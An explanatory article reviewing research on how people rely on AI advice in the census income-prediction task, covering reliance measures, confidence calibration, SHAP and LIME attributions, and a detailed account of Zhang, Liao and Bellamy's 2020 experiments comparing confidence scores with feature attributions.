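# Feature attributions and confidence scores as aids to relying on an AI in income prediction

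## The income prediction task and how reliance on an AI is measured

Researchers use the income prediction task to study how people take advice from an AI. Participants read a few facts about a person from US census data and judge whether that person earns more than a set amount, usually $50,000 a year. The AI, a statistical model trained on thousands of similar records, makes the same prediction and is sometimes wrong. Researchers vary what participants learn about the AI's answer and check whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

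A confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer, which ranges from 50% to 100% when there are two possible answers. A feature attribution explains a single prediction by giving each attribute of the person, such as age or occupation, a positive or negative number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. SHAP, a widely used method, derives these numbers from Shapley values in game theory.

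### One trial

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran the best-known comparison of feature attributions and confidence scores, with workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial begins with a table of eight attributes of a person. In one example, the person is a white man of 50, married, with 10 years of education, who works 40 hours a week for a private employer in an executive or managerial job. Beside each value, the table shows how many out of ten people with that value earn more than $50,000. The number is 5 for the executive job, 4 each for his age and his marriage, and 2 for the 40-hour week. These figures make up for participants' limited knowledge of American wages, but participants still have to combine eight separate chances into one judgement.

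After a ten-second countdown, the participant can submit a first guess. The AI's answer then appears, either alone or with extra information, such as how many times out of ten the model is right about people like the one being judged. If the two answers differ, the participant picks one of them as final; if they match, the software records the shared answer. The participant then learns whether they and the model were right. They earn 5 cents for a correct final answer and lose 2 cents for a wrong one. Each participant does 20 practice trials and then 40 that count.

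Other studies have changed nearly every part of this procedure. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) showed the AI's suggestion beside the table from the start, asked for one decision per trial, and gave feedback after each. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) kept the first guess and the final answer, but revealed the correct answer only in three practice trials. They also presented the attributions as sentences, which a language model wrote from the three attributes that counted most. These choices affect what participants can learn. For example, someone who gets feedback on 60 trials can work out roughly how accurate the AI is without seeing attributions or confidence scores.

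### The Adult dataset

Most of the profiles come from UCI's *Adult* (1996), a dataset in the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine. Each of its 48,842 records lists 14 attributes of a person and whether their yearly income was above $50,000. Barry Becker extracted the records from what the documentation loosely calls the 1994 census database, keeping people over 16 with some working hours and an income above $100. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records more specifically to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly Census Bureau survey of about 60,000 households.

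No experimenter shows participants all 14 attributes. One is a survey weight, which the Census Bureau computes to make the sample representative, and education appears twice, as a label and as a number. Zhang and colleagues used eight attributes, and Tsuchiya and Baba used seven. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) used only five so that lay people could form their own rule after a few cases.

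The task appeals to experimenters partly because it is easy to run. It needs little expertise and carries little risk, as Ma and colleagues note, and people estimate one another's earnings in everyday life. The true answers are recorded, so researchers can score every decision. People and models are also fairly close in accuracy. Unaided participants got about 70% right in a pilot by Ma and colleagues and 65% in the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The model in the latter experiment got 84% right on a random sample of records and 75% on the harder mix of cases chosen for the trials. Zhang and colleagues wanted the gap to be small. In an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive text, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise their scores, whether or not it helps them tell good advice from bad.

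The accuracy figures are less impressive given the class balance. According to the dataset's original notes, which the *uci census codebook* reproduces, 23.93% of the people earned more than $50,000 and 76.07% did not, so always answering "below" is right 76% of the time. The notes also list error rates of about 14% to 21% for 16 methods from the 1990s, which means those methods were right 79% to 86% of the time. A quarter of a century later, Ding and colleagues trained a far more modern method on a close reconstruction of the data and got 86.4%, almost the same as the best of the earlier results.

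Experimenters choose the balance of cases that participants see. Ma and colleagues used equal numbers above and below the threshold, so a constant answer would score 50%. Tsuchiya and Baba preserved the original balance in their 50 test cases and used AIs that were right on 35 of them. A participant who always answered "below" in their income task should have scored about 75%, more than the AI's 70% and the 71% averaged by participants with one AI. This makes it hard to say what would count as good reliance on such an AI.

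### Weaknesses of the data, and a replacement

The age of the records is the obvious problem. A participant in the 2020s who judges a salary from 1994 by today's wages will guess "above" too often, and may then overrule a model that has the period right. Tsuchiya and Baba dealt with this by telling participants that the profiles reflected the United States around 1994. (Their participants were crowd workers in Asia answering in Japanese, so the country may have been as unfamiliar as the decade.)

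The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary. Ding and colleagues found that it stood at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, when the median was $26,000, but at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. The great majority of women and Black people in the dataset therefore fall below it, and a standard model is right for 92.7% of the women and 91.4% of the Black people, compared with 85% of people overall. Ding and colleagues were writing about research on algorithmic fairness, where the threshold distorts comparisons between groups. In experiments on reliance, it makes most profiles of women easy cases, which a participant can get right from the row for sex alone.

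Showing participants sex, race and marital status can make their reliance on the AI harder to interpret. Marital status was the most important attribute for the model that Zhang and colleagues used, and their table also listed sex and race. An attribution display shows participants that the model used these attributes. Some may then reject an answer because the reason looks unfair, even if they think the answer is probably correct, and a measure of reliance cannot distinguish this from spotting an error. Ma and colleagues used five attributes, which included marital status but not sex or race.

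Ding and colleagues proposed replacing Adult with ACSIncome, a dataset built from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and federal law requires them to answer. The nationwide version for 2018 has 1,664,500 records with 10 attributes. At the $50,000 threshold, always giving the same answer is right 63.1% of the time and the best model they tried is right 79.7% of the time, a larger improvement than models achieve on Adult. ACSIncome is also more recent, and researchers can change the threshold or choose a state and a year between 2014 and 2018. Behzad and colleagues used the 2018 California data with a threshold of $80,000. Like Adult, ACSIncome includes sex, race and marital status, and all three were in the table that Behzad and colleagues showed to participants.

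Even with newer data, the task is not fully solvable, because two people with identical attributes can earn very different amounts. Ding and colleagues conclude that even the best possible model would almost certainly misclassify many people, and they suspect that well-tuned models are already close to the best achievable accuracy. If so, many of the AI's errors concern people who are unusual for their profile, and a participant who sees the same attributes as the model could not identify these errors from the table. In such cases, a display can at most show that the answer is uncertain.

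### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Three terms in this literature sound alike, but in practice one can be present without the others. Model calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right at each score. Trust calibration means that the participant follows the AI more in cases where it is more likely to be right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

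Ma and colleagues, for example, picked 20 profiles. The model's confidence averaged 60% on ten of them, where it was right on six, and 80% on the other ten, where it was right on eight. The model was therefore well calibrated on these profiles, regardless of what participants did.

Suppose a participant follows the AI on all ten high-confidence cases and overrules it on all ten low-confidence ones. Their trust calibration is about as strong as it can be, but they get only 12 of the 20 cases right. They get eight of the first ten right and four of the second, since overruling the AI gives the correct answer only where the AI was wrong. Following the AI on every case would have scored 14, and perfectly appropriate reliance would have scored 20. The participant followed the AI on two cases where it was wrong (overreliance) and overruled it on six where it was right (underreliance).

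In any task with two possible answers, the AI's confidence in the one it chooses is never below 50%. If the model is well calibrated and a person has only its score to go on, the AI's answer is therefore at least as likely to be right as the other one. Overruling the AI helps only when the person has better grounds for their own answer in that particular case.

### Switch percentage and agreement percentage

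Most experimenters measure how far people follow the AI by agreement percentage, switch percentage, or both. Agreement percentage is the share of all trials in which the participant's final answer matches the AI's. Switch percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant adopts the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the same definitions as formulas, under the names agreement fraction and switch fraction.

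The two can diverge widely, as ten trials each from two imaginary participants show:

| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| First guess same as the AI's | 8 | 4 |
| First guess different | 2 | 6 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement percentage | 80% | 80% |
| Switch percentage | 0% | 67% |

Participants A and B have the same agreement, although A never took the AI's advice and B usually did after initially disagreeing with the AI. If *a* is the share of trials in which a participant and the AI agree from the start and *s* is the switch percentage, then agreement equals *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*, provided that nobody abandons an initial answer that matches the AI's. When *a* is large, agreement is high however often people switch. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, participants with a single AI had an average agreement of 86% and an average switch percentage of 54%,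 which implies that they initially agreed with the AI in about 70% of trials.

Zhang and colleagues regard switch percentage as the stricter measure for this reason. But it uses fewer trials, because only disagreements count, and it requires a first guess, which a one-step design like that of Behzad and colleagues does not collect. Asking for a first guess may also change the behaviour under study. Ma and colleagues use this step to make people rely less on the AI, and some of their participants reported that they stuck to their answer once they had thought a case through. Even so, the two-step trial has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used it.

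Neither percentage reflects who was right, as Raees and Papangelis stress. A switch percentage of 54% could come from someone who switches almost only to correct advice or from someone who switches at random. Two other measures separate the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person whose first guess was wrong switches to a correct AI. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person whose first guess was right keeps it against a wrong AI. For the single-AI group in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, the averages were 59% and 49%. Participants therefore barely distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, switching to the AI's answer in 59% of the disagreements where it was right and 51% of those where it was wrong.

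Definitions of overreliance also differ on whether to include cases where a participant guesses wrongly, the AI then gives the same wrong answer, and the participant keeps it. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use a definition that counts this as overreliance, since the final answer matches wrong advice. The measures that split disagreements between the participant and the AI exclude these cases because the AI changed nothing. If people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes in an experiment, the first definition will produce a much higher measure of overreliance.

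### Why experimenters watch what people do

It would be simpler to ask participants how much they trust the AI, and many experimenters do ask, on rating scales. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a methodological paper on explainable AI, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argues that questionnaires may fail to capture the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues relied on switching and agreement because earlier work had found self-reported trust a poor guide to what people do, and what they do determines the outcome. (They still call both percentages measures of "trust", a habit that runs through much of this literature.)

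Later results from the same task support them. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, how often people followed the AI's wrong answers varied with how its advice was presented, but ratings of trust did not differ significantly. Behzad and colleagues also found differences in how often people followed the AI, but none in how much they said they trusted it. In other tasks, reported trust is only sometimes linked to reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people judged the carbohydrates in meals, those who reported more trust followed the AI's wrong answers more often when identifying the source of the carbohydrates, but not in their overall decisions.

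People's ratings of an AI can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Questionnaires remain useful because they can show that people have noticed something about the quality of advice even when they don't act on it. In the same paper, participants who received no feedback did not distinguish good advisers from bad ones in their behaviour, but did to some extent in their ratings.

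## What a confidence score and a feature attribution each tell a person

For each person in the census data, the model outputs a probability *p* that their income is above the threshold. The confidence score and the feature attribution are both based on this probability. The AI answers "above" if *p* is more than 50% and "below" otherwise. The confidence score is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so a person with a *p* of 10% gets the answer "below" with 90% confidence. A feature attribution divides the model's output among the person's attributes.

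### From probability to confidence score

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the score by ten, rounded it, and told participants that the model was right that many times out of ten for similar people. They chose this wording because earlier work found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Rounding hides the difference between scores of 86% and 94%, which both become 9 out of 10. It also turns 96% into 10 out of 10, which wrongly suggests that the model cannot be mistaken.

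The word "similar" can also mislead, because calibration concerns only the average over everyone who gets the same score, and these people may have little else in common. A calibrated model could give a score of 80% to two groups of equal size and be right for 95% of one group and 65% of the other. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires the scores to match the outcomes within many overlapping groups at once and takes much more data to meet.

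A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless. Suppose a model gave everyone in the Adult dataset a 24% chance of earning more than $50,000, which is about the share who do. The model would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its score would be the same for everyone, so it could not help a person decide which answers to overrule.

### Checking and repairing calibration

The simplest way to check confidence scores is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct predictions. The table shows this comparison for an invented model and 1,000 records left out of its training.

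| Confidence | Records | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

The model is overconfident in every bin. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of records in each bin, is 5.8 points. According to Hullman and colleagues, this error limits how much a person can lose by taking the scores at face value, although the real loss may be much smaller.

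Each bin needs many records. With 100 records, the 60% in the second row has a standard error of about 5 points, so that gap could be chance. The standard error in the last row is only 1.5 points, so a gap of 6 points is unlikely to be chance. The 40 trials a participant sees in an experiment are far too few to check a model's calibration, so researchers have to use a larger set of records.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the person earns more than the threshold and 0 if not. A *p* of 90% adds a penalty of 0.01 if the person is above the threshold and 0.81 if they are below. The model that gives everyone a 24% chance gets about 0.18, despite its near-perfect calibration, while a forecaster who knew every answer would get 0. The score therefore combines whether the probabilities are accurate on average with how well they separate high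 earners from low earners. Its main advantage is that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Two common methods repair poor calibration by learning a correction from extra records with known outcomes. One of them, Platt scaling, replaces the raw score *s* with 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)), an S-shaped curve whose parameters *a* and *b* are fitted to those records. The raw score is often in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the uncorrected confidence. In that case, if *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0, a confidence of 90% falls to 79%.

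Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower probability. The method sorts the records by score, and wherever the share of high earners drops as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined share. The correction therefore rises in steps. It can fix distortions that Platt's curve cannot, but it tends to fit noise when there are few records.

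Zhang and colleagues found that their models' probabilities matched the outcomes very well, so the probabilities needed no correction. Other models' scores may need correcting. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, warn that raw scores are often poorly calibrated and may mislead the people who use them.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

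The effect of one attribute on a model's output usually depends on the others. For example, being married may raise the output more for an executive than for a cleaner, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between marriage and occupation. Game theorists face the same problem when they divide a team's winnings among its players. Their solution, the Shapley value, adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the total. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats the attributes as players and the model's output as the winnings.

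With *M* attributes, the contribution of attribute *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other attributes, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of attributes in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the attributes in S come before *i*. The value v(S) is the model's average output given only the attributes in S, so the second bracket is the change in that average from adding attribute *i* to S.

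An invented model has two attributes and an average output of −1.15 in log-odds. The output is −0.15 given only that a person is married, −0.35 given only that they are an executive, and 1.05 given both. Marriage adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 1.2. The executive job adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, so its contribution is 1.0. Adding the two contributions to −1.15 gives exactly 1.05.

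The base value plus all the contributions always equals the model's output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that only one additive method combines it with two other properties. One is that a missing attribute gets a contribution of zero. The other is that if a model changes so that an attribute adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall. The method takes a lot of computation because eight attributes have 40,320 possible orders, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

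The formula also doesn't specify how to calculate the model's output when only some attributes are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main approaches. The marginal approach fills in the missing attributes from other people's records, whatever the known attributes are. The conditional approach averages only over people who share the known attributes. The two agree only if the attributes are independent, which census attributes are not. If a model uses marital status but ignores age, the marginal approach gives age a contribution of zero. The conditional approach can give a 50-year-old a positive contribution for age, because 50-year-olds are more likely to be married than 20-year-olds. Both sets of bars add up to the same output, but participants would see different reasons for it.

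Switching to another attribution method can make a bigger difference. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading contributions as causes. A large positive bar for marital status does not mean getting married would raise someone's pay.

### Two cases with the same top reason

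To get from a SHAP display to a confidence score, a reader has to know the scale. On the log-odds scale, 0 means 50%, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%, while negative numbers mean less than 50%. Here are two invented people whom the AI places above the threshold:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Marital status | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Occupation | +0.7 | +0.7 |
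| Education | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Hours per week | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Age | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 2.25 | 0.15 |
| Confidence in "above" | about 90% | about 54% |

If the model is well calibrated, it is wrong about 10% of the time at the first score and 46% of the time at the second. Yet marital status has the largest bar in both cases, with the same length. A participant who checks only whether the top reason is sensible cannot tell the two cases apart.

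Looking at the other bars helps, since two of them point downwards in case B, but counting bars is also unreliable. Five positive contributions of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 add up to 1.15, which only cancels the base value and leaves the model's confidence at 50%. Readers can also easily forget the base value. In case B, they would then add up the contributions to get 1.3 and put the model's confidence at 79% instead of 54%.

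Zhang and colleagues gave the base value its own bar. They note that a reader could in theory infer low confidence from a sum close to zero, but they suspect that people without machine learning training would not think of this. The inference works on the log-odds scale if the reader includes the base bar, but not on the probability scale, where the model is least confident at 50%. If the base value were 24%, for example, contributions that sum to zero would leave the prediction at 24%, which is 76% confidence in "below".

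Weerts and colleagues used the probability scale in an experiment on the Adult data. The base value was the model's average score, and participants also saw the score for the case, so they did not have to add up the bars. Probabilities are more familiar than log-odds, and a reader can add them as percentage points. But software has to compute a new attribution for this scale rather than convert the log-odds bars one by one, because raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while raising them from 2 to 3 adds only 7. The new attribution may rank the attributes differently.

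Recalibrating the confidence score can also make it disagree with the feature attribution. If a developer uses Platt scaling to reduce the score in case A from 90% to 79% but leaves the attribution alone, the bars will still add up to 90%. On the log-odds scale, the developer can correct this by multiplying the base value and every contribution by *a*, then adding *b* to the base value. This adjustment doesn't work for isotonic regression, so the developer has to recompute the attribution for the corrected model.

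### LIME and anchors

LIME is an older attribution method than SHAP, and its bars look similar. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, create many altered copies of a case, run the model on each, and fit a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original case. If *f* is the original model, *g* the simple one and π(*z*) the weight of a copy *z*, the fit minimises the sum of π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]². It also keeps only a limited number of attributes so that a person can understand the result. The explanation consists of the weights of these attributes in the simple model.

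LIME therefore approximates how the model behaves near the case, whereas SHAP divides up the output for the case itself. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, so a reader who adds up its bars may get the wrong confidence score. The choice of scale also matters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a linear model fitted to probabilities can predict impossible values, such as 110%. Fitting it to log-odds avoids this, but then the weights no longer represent changes in probability.

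LIME alters the copies at random, so running it twice on the same case can give different bars. LIME's inventors considered it fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the randomness as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

An anchor explains a prediction with a rule, so the reader has no bars to add up. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give an example from the Adult data: if a person lives in the United States, is married and works more than 45 hours a week, the model predicts an income above $50,000. To find a rule, the software starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time, choosing whichever seems to make the model's answer most stable. It stops when the rule reaches a required precision, which the inventors set at 95%.

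Precision is how often the model gives the same answer for altered cases that meet the rule. It concerns only what the model predicts, though it is easily mistaken for a confidence score. Suppose a well-calibrated model gave everyone who met the rule a 54% probability of having an income above the threshold. It would answer "above" for all of them, so the rule would have a precision of 100%, even though 46% of the answers were wrong. A longer rule may be a weak clue that the model is less confident, because Ribeiro and colleagues note that borderline cases can need more conditions.

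### What an explanation can add

In principle, a full SHAP display contains more information than a confidence score. Someone who can add the bars and convert the total to a probability can work out the score, and can also see how much each attribute contributed to it. But the software computes both displays from only the model and the person's attributes, so a reader who already knew how likely people with each combination of attributes were to earn more than $50,000 would learn nothing about the person's income from either one.

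Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, state this argument in terms of decision theory. They imagine an ideal agent who knows how every possible piece of information relates to the truth. R(V) is the average payoff this agent gets by making the best decision each time after seeing the information V. R(∅) is the best average payoff without any information about the case. The value of the information is the difference:

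Δ = R(V) − R(∅)

If each right answer on the Adult data scores one point, R(∅) is 76%, the accuracy of always answering "below". Ding and colleagues' best model reached about 86%, so the attributes add at least about 10 percentage points. The same calculation on ACSIncome gives about 17 points.

If X stands for the attributes, Ŷ for the AI's answer and Z for the explanation, Guo and colleagues prove that:

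R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Anyone with X and Ŷ can compute Z, and anyone who also has Z can ignore it, so X and Ŷ support equally good decisions with or without Z. If X includes everything the model uses, the AI's answer is redundant as well, and R(X, Ŷ) equals R(X). The proof assumes that explanations contain no randomness, but the conclusion also holds for LIME, because its random noise carries no information about anyone's income.

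The same reasoning applies to a confidence score, so the proof gives no reason to show confidence instead of feature attributions. If one display helps more than the other, it must be because of the limits of real readers.

Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of imperfect reader. Some cannot extract everything that the attributes reveal, and an explanation may save them effort. For example, one profile in Zhang and colleagues' experiment describes a married executive of 50. If the eight chances in his table are treated as independent clues and combined in log-odds, they give a probability of about 80%. But being 50, male and married are overlapping clues, so the true figure is probably lower. Few participants could correct for the overlap in their heads, but a model can learn to do so from thousands of records, and its attribution shows the result.

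Other readers have useful knowledge but are unsure whether to accept the AI's answer. They may compare the explanation's reasons with their own view of what matters, and trust the AI more when the two agree. This strategy fails in the invented cases above if the reader looks only at marital status, because its contribution is the same in both.

A reader who knows nothing about how attributes relate to income, or about how often the model is right, has no basis for judging the model's reasons. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a person needs direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is correct. A confidence score gives this probability directly, but a person reading a SHAP display has to calculate it.

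The framework also distinguishes an explanation's potential value from its actual effect. The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H), where H is the decisions people make without the explanation. This is the most anyone could gain from information in the attributes that those decisions do not already reflect. The behavioural value is how much the explanation actually changes people's average payoff, which researchers can measure in a randomised experiment.

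Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments with text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, a task they were bad at. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Because random highlights carry no information about the review, much of the gain from the real ones may have been unrelated to the model's reasons. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

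Explanations are more useful when people have information that the model doesn't use. Hullman and colleagues show that a rational person needs only a calibrated probability if they have no such information that is relevant. A doctor who has met the patient may have some, and could then make a worse decision by following the model's probability than by trusting their own judgement. In most income prediction experiments, though, participants see much the same attributes as the model uses, and what they can add is general knowledge about work and pay.

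A feature attribution can sometimes expose a bad reason for a prediction. In the experiment by Weerts and colleagues, one group of students noticed that a positive capital gain had lowered the model's probability of a high income. They found this counter-intuitive and took it into account when judging a fairly low score. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, a weakness that was not apparent from its accuracy.

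Even a well-founded objection is hard to use without knowing the model's confidence. Suppose a participant thinks marital status should not count and removes its contribution, which is 1.3 in both cases. (This correction is rough, since the other contributions partly depend on marital status.) The probability of a high income in case A falls from 90% to 72%, so "above" is still the better answer. In case B it falls from 54% to 24%, so the answer changes and the objection is a reason to overrule the AI.

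The value of a display depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that the value of an AI's predictions depends on the AI's and the person's information taken together, so a more accurate AI is not necessarily more helpful. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a display in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They calculated how much each attribute contributed to the part of the AI's information that people's own guesses lacked, and highlighted the attributes that contributed a lot.

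In a test of the display, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI. Two of the six attributes were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so the AI could use them but participants could not interpret them. With this AI, participants reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points without any explanation, 5.88 with ordinary SHAP values, and 6.94 with SHAP values and the highlights. With a similarly accurate AI that did not use the two disguised attributes, the reduction with highlights was only 5.31 points.

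The result fits the theory, since the reasons alone added nothing and showing people where the AI had information they lacked helped somewhat. But Guo and colleagues created that difference in information by disguising two attributes, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept. Unlike an ordinary attribution, their method also needed true prices and an earlier group's guesses to determine what to highlight.

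## The 2020 experiment that compared the two displays

People can in theory read a model's confidence from the bars of a SHAP display, but it takes an experiment to find out whether ordinary people do. In the first of two experiments for their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues had 72 people make income predictions with or without the model's confidence score. In the second, nine more people saw feature attributions instead, and the researchers compared their results with those of 18 people from the first.

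### Experiment 1: the confidence score

Zhang and colleagues expected that people who saw the score would follow the AI more when its confidence was higher, and that their final answers would be more accurate as a result. They paid each participant $3, plus the bonus, for about half an hour. (Nearly half were in their thirties, and 19 were women.)

The experiment varied whether participants saw the confidence score, whether they saw the AI's answer before making a final choice, and whether the model used all eight attributes in the table or only seven. This made eight conditions, with nine people randomly assigned to each. The groups are small, but every participant counts towards the test of each factor. To test the confidence score, for example, one can compare the 36 people who saw it with the 36 who did not.

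The participants who could not see the AI's answer made their own guess, then either kept it or handed the case to the AI. Zhang and colleagues considered this a stricter test of trust. It also resembles real situations in which someone has to delegate a decision in advance. These participants still found out after each trial whether the AI had been right.

The seven-attribute model lacked marital status, the most important attribute. The instructions told participants who worked with this model about the omission, and a label in the table marked marital status as extra information for them. This was meant to test whether people rely less on an AI when they have information it lacks. The model's accuracy on a random sample of records was only slightly lower without marital status, at 83% instead of 84%.

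A random sample would have contained mostly confident predictions, so Zhang and colleagues divided the confidence range from 50% to 100% into five equal bands. For each participant, they drew eight cases at random from each band and shuffled the 40 cases. A calibrated model should be right about 55% of the time in the lowest band, 95% in the highest and 75% overall, and the AI's overall accuracy was 75%. Because participants saw different cases, the results do not depend on a handful of unusual profiles.

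In the 20 practice trials, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each guess. Those in the confidence conditions also saw the AI's confidence score, which gave them a chance to learn that high scores usually meant correct answers. At the end of practice, everyone learned their own accuracy and the AI's over the last ten trials.

The paper's statistical tests are analyses of variance. Each produces F, the ratio of the differences between conditions to those expected from chance variation. The p-value is the probability of an F at least that large if the conditions made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. The second number in brackets after F reflects how much information there is for estimating chance variation. For comparisons between people in this experiment, it is 64 (72 people minus eight groups).

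Participants who saw the confidence score chose the AI's answer more often (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). The increase came from cases where the model was more than 80% confident. Between 50% and 80%, the score made little difference, though below 60% people who saw it seemed to follow the AI slightly less than people who did not. The evidence that the score's effect varied with the model's confidence was much stronger than the evidence for the overall increase (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). People without the score showed no significant tendency to follow the AI more when it was more confident (F(4,128) = 1.84, p = .126), even after 20 practice trials with feedback.

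Hiding the AI's answer did not significantly change the pattern (F(4,256) = 0.266, p = .899). High scores therefore led people to hand a case to the AI even when they could not see its answer. Neither the hidden answer (p = .643) nor the missing attribute (p = .792) significantly affected how often people chose the AI. Zhang and colleagues call the result for the missing attribute rational, since the two models were about equally accurate.

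Agreement percentage showed the same pattern, but more weakly, as one would expect from the less strict measure. It again differed more between high-confidence and low-confidence cases for people who saw the confidence score (F(4,256) = 3.82, p = .005).

People's first guesses were right 65% of the time, and only 14 of the 72 participants scored below 60%. The average bonus of $1.16 implies that about 70% of final answers were right, since 28 right answers out of 40 would earn 5 cents each and the 12 wrong ones would lose 2 cents each. Always taking the AI's answer would have earned about $1.30 on average. Showing the AI's confidence score made no significant difference to final accuracy. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, even on its least confident cases, where Zhang and colleagues had expected human judgement to help. They suspect that people and the AI tended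 to get the same cases wrong.

### Experiment 2: the feature attributions

Zhang and colleagues thought that feature attributions might indirectly reveal the model's uncertainty. If no attribute stands out in a doubtful case, people could become more cautious.

In the second experiment, participants saw a bar for each of the eight attributes but no confidence score. Orange bars pointed towards an income above $50,000 and blue bars towards one below it, and a light blue bar at the bottom gave the base value. Everyone saw the AI's answer, because participants could have worked it out anyway from whether the orange or the blue bars were longer in total. Everyone also used the full model, since the missing attribute had made no significant difference in the first experiment.

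The task, practice and pay were otherwise the same, but this experiment had only nine participants. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment who had also used the full model and seen its answers. One group had seen the confidence score as well, while the other, the baseline group, had seen only the answer.

The three groups differed in how often they switched to the AI's answer (F(2,24) = 4.17, p = .028) and in how their switching changed with the model's confidence (F(8,96) = 3.81, p < .001). In the confidence group, switching rose with the score, while in the other two it stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues then compared the groups in pairs using Tukey's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons. The confidence group switched more than either the baseline group (p = .011) or the attribution group (p < .001). The attribution and baseline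 groups did not differ significantly (p = .66).

The groups did not differ significantly on the other measures, agreement percentage (F(2,24) = 0.637, p = .537) and final accuracy (F(2,24) = 0.810, p = .457). However, the confidence group's average agreement was higher when the model was more than 70% confident, and the attribution group had the lowest final accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attributions had improved neither trust calibration nor accuracy. They cited as support the earlier experiment on deceptive text, where explanations had made people accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong. That result suggests that explanations are poor at helping people tell good advice from bad. But it is also evidence that explanations can change how often people follow an AI, which counts against the idea that they have no effect.

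### How firm the confidence result is

Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that confidence scores affect when people follow the AI. They assigned people to the conditions at random, and the effect appeared both when the AI's answer was visible and when it was hidden. The main test also compares each person's behaviour on high-confidence cases with their own behaviour on low-confidence ones. This largely cancels out differences in how willing people generally are to take advice, which is why 72 people were enough to give a clear result.

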